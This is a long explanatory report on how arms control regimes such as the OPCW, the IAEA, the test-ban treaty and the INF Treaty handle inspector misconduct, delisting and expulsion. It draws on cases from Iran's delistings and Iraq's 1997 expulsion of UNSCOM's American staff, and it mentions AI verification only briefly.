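# Sanctions against international inspectors who commit misconduct: arms control practice and its use for AI verification

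## International inspectors, their misconduct and who can establish it

International inspectors enter another country's military bases, laboratories and factories to check whether that country is keeping to an arms control treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends them to civil nuclear sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends them to chemical plants and weapons stores under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union sent their own officials to each other's missile bases. Inspectors see things their hosts would rather keep private, and their reports can lead to sanctions against a state, so a dishonest or careless inspector can do a good deal of harm.

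An inspector commits misconduct by breaking the treaty's rules, the employer's rules or criminal law, either while doing the job or by using it. A government can refuse to admit a particular inspector or order one to leave, an employer can recall or dismiss its inspector, and a court can try the case if immunity does not prevent it. The available responses depend on who employs the inspector, whom the misconduct harmed and whether someone with the authority to establish the facts has done so. An international agreement on AI that relied on inspectors would face the same questions.

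### What happens on a visit

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex contains the rules for inspections, and the part on how inspections are conducted is available in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The convention's annexes are as binding on states as its articles, according to the same site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

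Before any inspection, the OPCW's secretariat sends every member state a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities, ranks and qualifications. A state accepts them unless it objects in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list. This procedure is called designation. When an inspection is due, the OPCW's Director-General notifies the inspected state of the site, the type of inspection, the time and place of arrival and the name of every team member. The state has one hour to acknowledge the notice. Its officials may check the team's equipment at the border, and must then help the team reach the site within 12 hours.

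Site staff brief the inspectors for at most three hours. In India, that briefing includes the plant's access restrictions and confidentiality rules, according to NACWC, the national authority for the convention. The inspectors then have a right to unimpeded access. They choose which items to examine, read the records they think relevant and interview staff. But the host's representatives may accompany the team, sit in on interviews and object to questions. The representatives normally take the photographs and samples themselves, at the inspectors' request, and may keep a copy of each photograph and a portion of each sample. The inspectors may not operate the plant or go beyond the mandate that the Director-General has issued for that visit.

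The team hands over its preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing, with a list of everything it will take away. The inspectors then have ten days to write a final report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The inspected state can attach comments, and the Director-General receives the report and any comments within 30 days of the inspection. If the facts suggest a violation, or if the state cannot clear up remaining doubts, the Director-General informs the Executive Council, the committee of 41 member states that supervises the OPCW.

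A government accepts inspection because it wants assurance that other states are complying too. Under the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017), states disclose enough to show compliance and in return get credible reassurance that unrelated secrets stay protected. An inspector may therefore ask only for information that the mandate requires. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may not record anything they learn by accident that has no bearing on the convention.

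While diplomats were still drafting the convention, Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported a widely shared fear that it would carry the highest risk of losing secrets in the history of arms control. Chemical companies worried about business information, and governments worried about military sites. He also gave reasons for calm. Britain had run four trial inspections at its own military facilities and concluded that inspectors could work effectively even where nuclear weapons are stored. At the IAEA, alleged staff misconduct had been rare and not very significant, and Greco thought the greater danger there was too much secrecy, which would leave outsiders unable to trust the results. This was one analyst's judgement of one organisation in 1991, and it may not apply to more intrusive inspections.

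### Two kinds of employer

An inspector works either for an international secretariat or for a foreign government, and the difference runs through everything that follows.

Findlay (2020), in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, compared the secretariats of the IAEA, the OPCW and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization. The last is provisional because the test-ban treaty is not yet in force, and it runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations but has no inspectors on its staff. Employees of all three swear to act in their organisation's interests and owe no allegiance at work to their country of origin. IAEA staff may not seek or accept instructions from outside the agency. OPCW inspectors may not pass what they learn about a member state to any other state, including their own. The secretariats are still not fully independent because,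 as Findlay points out, all three rely on member states for money and political support.

The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, by contrast, used national inspectors whose job was to report to their own governments. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished the two countries' intermediate-range land-based missiles, each government drew up a list of its own inspectors, and the other side's escorts accompanied them. According to Greco, these inspectors could disclose what they had learned only with the express permission of the inspecting party, meaning their own government.

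The same act can be misconduct for one inspector and duty for another. An OPCW inspector who briefs his own country's intelligence service on a visit commits a serious breach, whereas an INF inspector who briefed his government was doing the job it sent him to do. The INF inspector committed misconduct only if he looked at things the treaty did not cover or used equipment it did not allow.

The type of employer also affects who will investigate a complaint. A secretariat has some interest in punishing a leaker, because states will stop cooperating with an organisation that cannot keep secrets. A government, however, may have ordered the conduct that the other side is complaining about. Treaties between states provide forums for such disputes, but these consist of the states themselves. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), a 1990 agreement that limited tanks, artillery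 and aircraft, the parties' joint body can act only by consensus, so the accused inspector's own government can block any decision.

### Whom the misconduct harms

Sorting misconduct by victim is useful because the victim is usually the party with a reason to complain. The rules on access also suggest who would notice the misconduct first.

| Misconduct | Victim | Likely first to notice |
|---|---|---|
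| Leaking secrets | Inspected state and its companies | Inspected state, if the secret surfaces |
| Spying | Inspected state | Its escorts or security service |
| Exceeding the mandate | Inspected state | Its escorts, on the spot |
| Taking a bribe or hiding a violation | Other parties to the treaty | Colleagues on the team |
| False or biased report | Inspected state if the report accuses it wrongly; other parties if it clears a violator | Inspected state in the one case, perhaps nobody in the other |
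| Ordinary crime | Individuals | The victim and the local police |

Leaking is the most clearly defined form of misconduct. The OPCW's policy counts any unauthorised disclosure as a breach, regardless of the inspector's intent or the consequences. Ignoring the procedures for handling information is also a violation if it creates a clear risk of disclosure, so an inspector who leaves classified papers in a hotel room has broken the rules even if nobody reads them. Spying and exceeding the mandate tend to be alleged together, as when Iraq accused United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s of gathering intelligence for the United States.

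Bribery is harder to catch because the host has paid for the inspector's silence and will not complain, while the states being deceived have nobody on site and depend on the team's report. The Verification Annex provides some protection by requiring at least two laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site, which makes it hard to falsify a laboratory result. But this doesn't stop an inspector from deliberately avoiding the tank that would reveal a violation. Since inspectors choose what to examine, this is probably an easier way to hide a violation than falsifying a laboratory result.

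A falsely accused state can prove that a report is wrong more easily than the other parties can when a report wrongly clears a violator. The accused state can have its own copies of the photographs and its own share of the samples checked, while the other parties have nothing comparable. Bias is also a vaguer charge than leaking. Neither the confidentiality annex nor the general rules on inspections define it. The closest rule is in the OPCW's staff regulations and code of conduct, which require employees to keep their personal convictions from affecting their duties. Proving a breach means showing that an inspector's convictions affected their work, and a wrong conclusion alone does not show this.

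Ordinary crimes such as theft, assault or drunk driving need no special definition. Inspectors must obey the law of the country they are visiting, although their immunity may keep its courts from trying them.

### From allegation to measure

A misconduct case goes from complaint to consequence in four steps: an allegation, an investigation, a finding and a measure. An allegation is only a claim that an inspector did something wrong. A finding is a formal conclusion, by a body with the authority to make it, that a named inspector committed misconduct. The OPCW's policy sets out all four steps for breaches of confidentiality and sets a different threshold for each.

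Any OPCW member state can allege a violation, and its allegation alone obliges the Director-General to investigate. The state should make the allegation in writing and, if possible, give the time, the place, the type of information and the damage it fears. To act without a state's complaint, the Director-General needs "sufficient indication" of a violation, meaning facts that someone can state and that support a reasonable belief that it took place.

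The Director-General personally directs the investigation, though a senior official may carry it out. It begins with a preliminary review to determine whether there is a prima facie case, meaning that the evidence, if it holds up, would allow a reasonable person to conclude that the rules were broken. The Director-General can close the matter if there is no such case. If there is, investigators collect documents and interview staff, who have a duty to cooperate but must not be coerced. If the investigation takes longer than three months, the Director-General should send a progress report to the parties concerned, but not to the people under investigation.

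The Director-General's report must state whether there was a breach and, if so, how serious it was. Relevant factors include whether the inspector acted deliberately, what damage followed and whether anyone gained. If there was no breach, the report should exonerate the accused. The Director-General also chooses the measure, from internal discipline to lifting the inspector's immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

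When an inspector is accused of leaking, the head of the secretariat investigates, judges and imposes any punishment. Findlay explains that when a state is accused of breaking a treaty, by contrast, the secretariat supplies the facts and a governing body of states passes judgement. The inspector is an employee whose disgrace would also embarrass the secretariat, which could lead its head to hush the matter up or to make an example of the inspector.

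Under other arrangements, the inspected state helps decide, or decides alone, whether an inspector committed misconduct. If an inspected state believes that OPCW inspectors have abused their immunity, it consults the Director-General, and the two determine together whether an abuse took place. The CFE Treaty gave the inspected state the most say. According to Greco, once that state had itself ascertained that an inspector had broken the rules, the inspecting state had to strike that person from its list and remove him or her from the country on request.

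Some measures don't require a finding of misconduct. Under the Verification Annex, a state may object at any time to an inspector it has already accepted, without giving a reason. The objection takes effect 30 days after the OPCW receives it. The Director-General can suspend an employee or cut off access to files as soon as there is a prima facie case. Punishment has to wait for the report, and lifting immunity also requires a serious breach, individual responsibility and actual damage. The standard for keeping an inspector away from a site is therefore much lower than the standard for measures that affect the inspector's career or liberty. This seems sensible, but it means that a delisting doesn't show whether the inspector did anything wrong. The state may be removing a spy, or a competent professional who was close to finding something it wanted to hide.

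An investigation may establish only part of the suspected misconduct, and inspectors can sometimes challenge the outcome before a tribunal. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that two inspectors who had worked on the alleged chemical attack at Douma in Syria had disclosed confidential information to people with no need to know it, but found "insufficient evidential basis" to conclude that either had sent a leaked assessment to the website that published it. *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026) reports that the ILO Administrative Tribunal, a court in Geneva that hears staff disputes for many international organisations, later awarded one of the two men 20,000 euros because the OPCW had not followed due process.

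### Dissent and complaints about an organisation

Inspectors can disagree about evidence without committing misconduct. The Verification Annex expressly allows their differing observations to go into the file with the final report. An inspector can also argue with colleagues who are entitled to see the material, or write to the Director-General, without breaking any confidentiality rule. But an inspector who gives classified documents to outsiders to press a disagreement does break confidentiality rules, even if the inspector is right about the science.

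The line is clear on paper but causes problems in practice. An observation attached to a report is confidential, like the rest of the report, and the duty of secrecy continues after the inspector leaves the job. Someone who sincerely believes that managers have suppressed the truth, and who has lost the argument inside the organisation, therefore has no obvious lawful way to tell the public. Critics can present a finding about leaked documents as punishment for an opinion, and the organisation cannot easily answer them without releasing the material it is trying to protect.

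States also complain about whole organisations, which is different from charging a person with misconduct. Sabbagh (2019), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Sabbagh*, told the OPCW's member states on Syria's behalf that an inspector's leaked email about the Douma report raised many concerns. Such a speech, whether sincere or tactical, does not oblige the OPCW to investigate a breach, as a written allegation to the Director-General would. A dispute over a breach of confidentiality that involves both a state and the organisation can go to a commission of 20 people whom the member states appoint. The commission tries mediation first, and if that fails it can only recommend what the two sides should do next.

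## Refusing, delisting and recalling an inspector

An inspected state can keep out an inspector it distrusts. It may refuse the inspector before the first visit, or withdraw its acceptance later, which is called delisting. The organisation or government that employs the inspector can also recall him or her from a mission.

### Designation under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Each state should tell the OPCW in writing which of the proposed inspectors it accepts. If it does not reply within 30 days of acknowledging the list, its silence counts as acceptance, so a slow or unwilling ministry cannot block inspections by doing nothing. A ministry might try to keep the 30 days from starting by not acknowledging the list, but the Verification Annex requires states to acknowledge it immediately.

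A state can refuse an inspector without giving a reason. The text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site provides only that it "may include the reason for the objection". The refusal covers the state's own territory and any other place under its control. Only designated people may carry out verification, so the secretariat cannot send a refused inspector as an assistant instead. If it needs a replacement, it proposes another name, which goes through the same 30-day procedure. When one state runs a facility on another state's territory, both governments must have accepted every member of the team.

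When a state objects to an inspector it has already accepted, the objection takes effect after 30 days, and the inspector can still come during that time. If a government objects to an inspector on 1 March, she remains eligible until 31 March. If the OPCW announces an inspection on 20 March with her name on the team list, the government has to let her in. A state that has received notice of an inspection may not seek the removal of anyone on that team.

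The test-ban treaty has the same rule. *On-Site Inspections*, the Federation of American Scientists' commentary on that treaty's protocol, explains that without the rule, a state that knew an inspection was coming could use objections to delay or prevent it. The 30-day wait means that a government that merely guesses an inspection is coming also cannot clear the list of inspectors in time.

This protection disadvantages a government whose complaint is genuine. If it catches an inspector photographing the wrong building, the same inspector may be on the next team two weeks later. The government can ask the Director-General for consultations about an abuse of privileges, and a sensible Director-General would probably send someone else, or suspend the inspector if there is a prima facie case. But during those 30 days the Director-General decides, and the state has no right to insist on either.

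The annex also requires a state to accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to have people available and to rotate them, though it sets no figure. If the Director-General thinks that a state's refusals are preventing this or otherwise hampering the secretariat's work, he must refer the matter to the Executive Council. The council can treat the abuse of a treaty right as a compliance problem under Article VIII of the convention. It can ask the state to correct the problem within a set time, but it cannot appoint an inspector over the state's objection.

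### The IAEA and the test-ban treaty

The IAEA's 1972 model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, is the template for its agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons. It is more generous to the inspected state than the OPCW's rules are. The Director General of the IAEA sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to reply. He may designate only someone whom the state "has accepted", so he cannot designate a candidate if the state does not reply, whereas the OPCW would treat the candidate as accepted.

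The state can object to a designated inspector at any time, and the IAEA must then propose somebody else. There is no 30-day wait, and the state can still object after notice of an inspection has arrived. That notice comes a day or a week in advance, depending on the type of site, and must include the inspectors' names, so a state could object to one of them before the team leaves. The IAEA can avoid this by making some of its routine inspections without notice, as the model agreement permits.

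Under the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement from 1997, a state that does not reject a proposed inspector within three months has accepted that person. Silence has the opposite effect under the older rules. Iran followed its version of the protocol only from December 2003 to February 2006 and again for some years from 2016, according to the IAEA (2025). The older rules, in its 1974 safeguards agreement, therefore applied when it delisted dozens of inspectors in 2007.

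If a state's repeated refusals to accept inspectors would impede inspections, the Director General can refer them to the Board of Governors, the IAEA's governing body of 35 states, for "appropriate action". The model agreement does not define that action, but other clauses indicate what the Board could do. It may call on the state to take any step that is essential and urgent for verification, even while a dispute is being settled. If the agency can no longer verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, the Board may report the state to the United Nations Security Council. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, lists obstruction of inspectors among his examples of non-compliance in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020). He counts eight cases of non-compliance that had reached the Board by then, all of which arose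 from a state's nuclear material or activities rather than from a dispute over which inspectors it would accept.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty follows the chemical weapons model almost word for word. Its protocol (CTBTO, 2023) has the same 30 days for refusal, the same delay for later objections and the same ban on removing inspectors after notice of an inspection. Unlike the chemical weapons model, it lets member states nominate inspectors alongside the Director-General. No citizen of the inspected state or the requesting state may join the team, which removes the most obvious reason to refuse an inspector over nationality. The requesting state may send an observer, but the inspected state can refuse that observer within 12 hours after the Executive Council approves the inspection.

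Late objections would be almost useless under this treaty because an inspection team has to arrive within six days of a request. A government that objected to the listed seismologists only after setting off a secret nuclear explosion would be about three weeks too late to exclude them.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA model agreement | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to refuse a new name | 30 days from acknowledging the list | 30 days from the proposal | 30 days from acknowledging the list |
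| Effect of silence | Acceptance | No acceptance | Acceptance |
| Reason required | No | No | No |
| Later objection | Takes effect after 30 days | No waiting period | Takes effect after 30 days |
| Objection after notice of an inspection | Not allowed | No rule against it | Not allowed |
| Body that considers excessive refusals | Executive Council | Board of Governors | Executive Council |
| Status in October 2026 | In force since 1997 | Basis of agreements in force with most states | Not in force |

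### The inspector lists of the United States and Russia

The INF Treaty's inspection protocol limited each government's list of inspectors to 200 names and gave the other side 20 days to respond. If the inspected party later determined that an inspector had broken the inspection rules or committed a crime on its territory, it could notify the other side, which then had to remove the inspector from the list. This was closer to a misconduct procedure than anything in the three treaties above, because it linked removal to something the inspector had done. But the inspected party alone judged whether the inspector had done it, so the requirement limited removals only if that government judged honestly.

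New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, also used agreed lists of national inspectors. Neither treaty is in force today. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019 when the United States withdrew. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

While the lists were in use, reciprocity probably discouraged frivolous objections more than the wording did. Each government both sent and hosted inspectors, so if Moscow had rejected American inspectors without good reason, Washington could have rejected Russian ones. The IAEA can't retaliate in this way against Iran, because it has no nuclear plants for Iranians to inspect.

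### Recall

The inspecting body decides whether to recall an inspector. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the Director General may withdraw an inspector's designation for a particular state at the state's request or on his own initiative. A recall ends the assignment, and the employer decides separately whether to dismiss the inspector. An organisation may also recall inspectors for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Iran International reported, for example, that inspectors left Iran for safety reasons after the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025.

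An inspected state can achieve much the same result as a recall by delisting an inspector, but it has no say over what that person does back at headquarters. In January 2007, after barring Chris Charlier, the official in charge of inspections in Iran, from entering the country, Iran also demanded that the IAEA remove him from his post and stop him from seeing any reports on Iran, according to a press report in News Sniffer's *Iran rejects UN's chief inspector*. An unnamed Iranian diplomat accused him of passing on confidential information about nuclear sites. The US State Department called the demand outrageous and accused Iran of shopping for inspectors.

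Iran had the right to ban him from entry, but its case for denying him reports was much weaker. The model agreement allows information from inspections to go to agency staff who need it for their official safeguards duties, and few people, if any, needed reports on Iran more than the man supervising inspections there. Leaking secrets would have been a good reason to cut him off, but a charge that serious needed an investigation and a finding, and Iran made its demand without first obtaining a finding.

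Recall works differently when a government does its own inspecting, because it can replace an inspector at any time without admitting anything. Under the INF Treaty, each government could draw on a list of up to 200 inspectors. If the recalled inspector had been spying on orders, the replacement could receive the same orders, and the government would have lost only the use of one trained person. If the inspector had acted on his own, his government might be as angry as the host, but in both cases the host would see only that he had been replaced.

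The test-ban treaty would carry some of this over into an international organisation. A state that has nominated an inspector must tell the secretariat if that person can no longer do the job. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this means the state could remove its own nominee simply by making that declaration. It could use this power to withdraw an inspector who had disgraced himself or one who had proved too independent, and the secretariat would have no way to tell the difference.

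### Iran's withdrawals of designation

Iran has provided the best-known uses of delisting, in 2007, 2010 and 2023. (Its treatment of one inspector in 2019 and its restrictions of 2025 and 2026 were expulsions or exclusions from sites.)

On 23 December 2006 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in resolution 1737 for continuing to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same equipment can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. According to the IAEA Director General's report of the following February, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007), the agency received a letter from Iran on 17 January 2007 that refused 10 candidates proposed to replace departed staff and objected to 38 inspectors Iran had previously accepted. Newspapers generally reported only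 the 38 and dated the ban to 22 January. Dawn's *IAEA asks Iran to reverse decision* (2007) reported that Alaeddin Borujerdi, who chaired the Iranian parliament's national security commission, announced the ban to an Iranian news agency that day.

Iranian officials gave several explanations for the ban that were not very consistent. The foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, said Iran had the right to reject names on the agency's list, while a senior lawmaker called the ban the first step under a new law that required the government to revise its cooperation with the IAEA (McDonough, *Iran Bars 38 IAEA Inspectors*, 2007). Four days after Borujerdi's announcement, an anonymous diplomat told the state news agency that Iran was keeping out inspectors who neglected their legal duties and took "unprofessional measures" (Iran Watch, *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors from Nations in Support of UNSC Resolution*,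 2007).

Only the anonymous diplomat alleged misconduct, and his explanation is hard to believe given the inspectors' nationalities and the timing. The 38 inspectors were French, British, German and Canadian citizens, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Two Can Play at This Game* (2007). It is very unlikely that all the unprofessional inspectors came from four Western countries and that Iran noticed them within a month of a sanctions resolution. Retaliation against governments that had pressed for sanctions is a much simpler explanation.

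The IAEA replied to Iran on 23 January. It expressed regret, asked Iran to reconsider and warned of "diminished operational flexibility and less efficient use of resources". It had received no answer by the time of the February report. The agency was calmer still in public, where its spokeswoman, Melissa Fleming, said that the details of designation were confidential, that enough inspectors remained and that the agency could still do its work (IAEA, 2007). Anonymous agency sources said that 150 inspectors remained and that other countries had also withdrawn designations on occasion, according to a news report copied on the blog mparent7777 (2007), which is not a strong source.

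The agency's conclusions support the calm tone. In February it could still verify that Iran had not diverted any declared nuclear material. It could not rule out undeclared material or activities, but it blamed this on Iran's failure to answer old questions and apply the Additional Protocol. It did not mention the missing inspectors as a cause.

In June 2010, Iran delisted two IAEA inspectors who knew its sensitive sites, citing "false and wrong statements" in the agency's report of 31 May. Crail (2010), in *IAEA, Iran Clash on Inspections Report*, traced the dispute to a visit that January, when inspectors learned of research at an Iranian laboratory into pyroprocessing, a high-temperature technique that can produce uranium metal. Nuclear weapons experts had said that such experiments could be useful for making bomb material. When inspectors returned in April, the related equipment was gone.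 The IAEA report covered both visits, but Iran denied doing any pyroprocessing work or moving any equipment.

On 13 September the Director General, Yukiya Amano, told the Board that he had full confidence in the two inspectors' professionalism and impartiality. He wrote in his report that month that their removal "detracts from the Agency's capability" to carry out effective safeguards in Iran. France, Germany and the United Kingdom accused Iran of trying to intimidate the agency by targeting officials who knew its programme. The US ambassador, Glyn Davies, argued that banning inspectors for reporting accurately was unprecedented and that the Board should consider it under the clause on repeated refusals.

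Iran replied that it had accepted 150 inspectors, of whom only about ten were usually in the country. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of 118 developing countries that includes Iran, supported Iran. It argued that the IAEA had no right to reject Iran's justification, because safeguards agreements do not require a state to justify a delisting. The movement was probably right on this legal point. Safeguards agreements allow either side to take a dispute to three arbitrators whose decision is binding, but a former IAEA official told Crail that arbitrators would be unlikely to find the delisting unlawful. The official thought the Director General could only describe Iran's bad faith in his reports. The Board adopted no resolution on Iran that year.

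Iran went further on 16 September 2023, when Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, announced that it had withdrawn the designation of several inspectors with unusual knowledge of enrichment technology, shortly after withdrawing that of another. He estimated that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. Iran was by then enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, so the agency most needed inspectors with enrichment expertise.

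Iran's foreign ministry presented the decision as a response to the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which it accused of using the Board for political ends. The ministry did not accuse the inspectors of anything. Grossi condemned the decision as disproportionate and unprecedented. He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it, but said that Iran had used this right in a way that directly and seriously affected inspections.

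In June 2024, almost nine months after the withdrawals, the Board called on Iran to reverse them. In November Iran told the agency that it would consider accepting four other experienced inspectors. The offer was part of a negotiation about Iran's nuclear programme and had nothing to do with whether the removed inspectors deserved to come back.

### A measure that needs no proof

The case for letting states object without giving reasons is stronger than Iran's record might suggest. A security service that has caught an inspector meeting a foreign agent may not want to reveal how it knows. An investigation takes months, during which a real spy would still have access to a laboratory. Governments might also refuse to join a treaty that required them to admit a particular foreigner to their military sites unless they could prove something against that person. The right to refuse individuals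 is probably one of the conditions on which governments will accept inspection at all.

But a state can use the rule as easily against an effective inspector as against a guilty one. The IAEA's account is that the two inspectors lost their access in 2010 because they had reported correctly, while Iran's is that they lost it because they had reported falsely. The delisting would have taken the same form in either case. Evidence such as the inspectors' notes and the laboratory staff's memories of the visits might have helped to settle the matter, but nobody had to examine it before Iran's decision took effect.

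Delisting is also a rather weak punishment for a guilty inspector. An inspector whom one state rejects can keep working in every state that has not objected, as the Federation of American Scientists points out about the test-ban treaty. Those other states may never learn of the problem, because under the Chemical Weapons Convention the secretariat tells only the objecting state that the designation has ended, and the IAEA treats such matters as confidential. If a government rightly rejects an inspector for selling secrets, it protects itself but leaves other states exposed unless it also makes a formal complaint.

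An honest inspector can lose more from a delisting. The most experienced inspectors have spent years learning one country's programme, and much of that knowledge becomes useless in the field if that country delists them. An ambitious inspector may notice that blunt reports risk this outcome. The three European governments meant something like this when they spoke of intimidation, although there is no public evidence that any inspector softened a report on Iran as a result.

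The treaties' safeguards against misuse mostly depend on the number of inspectors refused, which is a poor measure of the damage. Going by the anonymous sources' figure of 150 remaining inspectors, in 2007 Iran removed about a fifth of those it had accepted, and the IAEA said it could manage. In 2010 Iran removed a little over one per cent, and the agency said that its capability had suffered. A cap on refusals would have applied to the 2007 ban but not to the two removals in 2010. The OPCW's rule is somewhat better than the IAEA's because its Director-General can go to the Executive Council whenever refusals "otherwise" hamper the secretariat's work, which could include the loss of two inspectors who know the facilities well.

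Obliging states to give reasons would not help much by itself. Iran gave a reason in 2010, which led to an exchange of statements in Vienna. A reason helps only if someone independent can test it and readmit the inspector if it is false, and none of these treaties gives anyone that power. An organisation that believes its inspector is innocent can defend that person in public and complain to its governing body, but it still has to send somebody else.

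## Expelling inspectors or barring them from sites

An inspected state can expel inspectors who are already in the country, sometimes ordering them to leave within hours, whereas a delisted inspector stays at headquarters. A state can also bar all inspectors from its sites without removing anyone from its list of accepted inspectors. The best-known cases are Iraq and Iran, and neither government accused most of the inspectors involved of individual wrongdoing.

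### Whether a state may order an inspector to leave

Governments expel one another's diplomats under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961. The host may declare a diplomat persona non grata (an unwelcome person) at any time and without giving a reason. The diplomat's own government must then recall him, and if it takes too long, the host may stop treating him as a diplomat. The host needs this power because it cannot prosecute a diplomat. But it has some reason to use the power sparingly, since the other government can expel one of the host's diplomats in return.

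The United Nations denies that states can expel its staff by declaring them persona non grata. It said so in 2021, after Ethiopia accused seven senior UN officials, most of them aid workers, of meddling in its affairs and gave them 72 hours to leave. A UN spokesman, Farhan Haq, said the doctrine applies to diplomats whom one state accredits to another (The National, 2021). According to DW, the UN also told Ethiopia that applying it to UN officials violated the UN Charter and the rules on their privileges. The Charter obliges member states to respect the international character of the staff's work and not to try to influence them. A government that could expel officials without giving a reason could easily influence those who remained.

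Ethiopia answered that it did not have to justify the expulsions, as Global Issues' *UN Chief, in an Unprecedented War of Words, Battles it out* (2021) reported. Some lawyers also disagree with the UN. Woldemariam, a law lecturer at the University of Newcastle, accepts that countries have the sovereign power to declare UN officials persona non grata, but wants them to use it with restraint. The UN's case seems stronger where a state has promised by treaty to let the staff work, because sovereignty does not excuse the state from keeping that promise.

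The UN correctly maintained that Ethiopia had no legal power to expel the seven officials, but it moved them out anyway. Haq explained that the UN depends on national authorities to keep its staff safe (Nastranis, 2021). An organisation with inspectors in a hostile country depends on the host authorities in the same way.

The IAEA's 1959 agreement on privileges and immunities contains a more precise rule. A state party may not expel an agency official for anything done in an official capacity. It may expel an official who has abused the right of residence through activities outside the job, but for ordinary staff the foreign minister must approve the order after consulting the Director General. Under this rule a state could expel an inspector for smuggling explosives but not for writing a hostile report. In practice, a state has little need to expel an individual IAEA inspector, because it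 can delist the inspector instead.

The rules for chemical weapons inspectors do not give the host state a right to expel them, but under the CFE Treaty the host state could require an offending inspector to leave the country.

A state that expels inspectors without a right to do so breaks the commitment it made to admit them, such as its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iraq had an even weaker legal case in the 1990s, because it was bound by Security Council resolutions and had no right to reject inspectors.

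### Iraq's expulsion of the Americans in 1997

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons, supervise their destruction and check that Iraq did not rebuild them. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, with UNSCOM's help. An embargo on Iraqi oil was to last until the inspectors could report that the work was done. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its experts, which later became its greatest weakness.

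On 29 October 1997 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, wrote that no American could take part in any UNSCOM activity inside Iraq, including inspections, interviews and surveillance flights, according to the Acronym Institute. IPS's *IRAQ* (1997) reported that he cited the slow progress of UNSCOM's work to justify the decision. On 12 November the Security Council unanimously passed resolution 1137, which restricted travel by Iraqi officials responsible for the obstruction, according to the United Nations (1997).

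Iraq responded the next day by expelling the Americans. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who then headed UNSCOM, sent the Council a copy of the order (Butler 1997, *Letter Dated 13 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman*). In two sentences, a department head in the Iraqi foreign ministry told UNSCOM's "American personnel" in Baghdad to leave that day by the highway to Amman, without naming anyone or making any accusation.

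The order applied to six people, who had about six and a half hours to leave after UNSCOM received it at 5:25 p.m. Butler asked Iraq to let them fly out with their colleagues the next morning, but they left by road and crossed into Jordan early that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baghdad Expels Americans; U.N. Team Pulls Out*.

Aziz had told the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, that UNSCOM could continue without them, using other officials, and that replacements would be welcome. If Butler had accepted, he would have lost six of his nearly ninety people. He refused what he called an "illegal separation of nationalities" and withdrew everyone except nine staff, who stayed to look after the Baghdad centre, according to the United Nations (1997) record of his press briefing.

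The Security Council supported him. That evening it issued a statement condemning the expulsion of staff "of a specified nationality" as a breach of its resolutions and demanding that Iraq revoke it (United Nations, *Security Council Condemns Iraq's Expulsion of Special Commission Members*, 1997). Russia then negotiated a settlement. On 20 November Iraq agreed to take back UNSCOM's full staff, including the Americans, and inspections resumed two days later, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology.

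UNSCOM lost about a week of inspections because Butler refused, but Iraq's later conduct suggests that he was right. In January 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with an inspection team because it had too many American and British members. If Butler had given up the Americans in November, he would probably have faced the same demand about the British soon afterwards. The IAEA, by contrast, carried on in 2007 after Iran delisted inspectors from four Western countries, but Iran, unlike Iraq, had a treaty right to do that.

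### The end of inspections and the spying reports

UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq ended after UNSCOM withdrew its own staff, not because Iraq expelled them. Iraq stopped cooperating in the autumn of 1998, and Butler pulled the inspectors out on 11 November. According to the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Executive Chairman of UNSCOM* (1998), he told reporters that he had acted on a "strong recommendation" from the United States, in an increasingly hostile atmosphere. Iraq backed down and the inspectors returned within days. In December Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing them, and he withdrew them again just before American and British aircraft began bombing on the 16th. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. The media criticism group FAIR later complained that a newspaper repeatedly reported that Iraq had expelled the inspectors.

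Three weeks after the bombing, Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post of 6 January 1999 that Annan believed he had convincing evidence that UNSCOM inspectors had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. The Boston Globe carried a similar story. Annan's spokesman denied the same day that Annan had any evidence. "We have only rumours," he said, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). He added that Annan had no operational oversight of UNSCOM, which answered to the Security Council. Butler told reporters, "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!", according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

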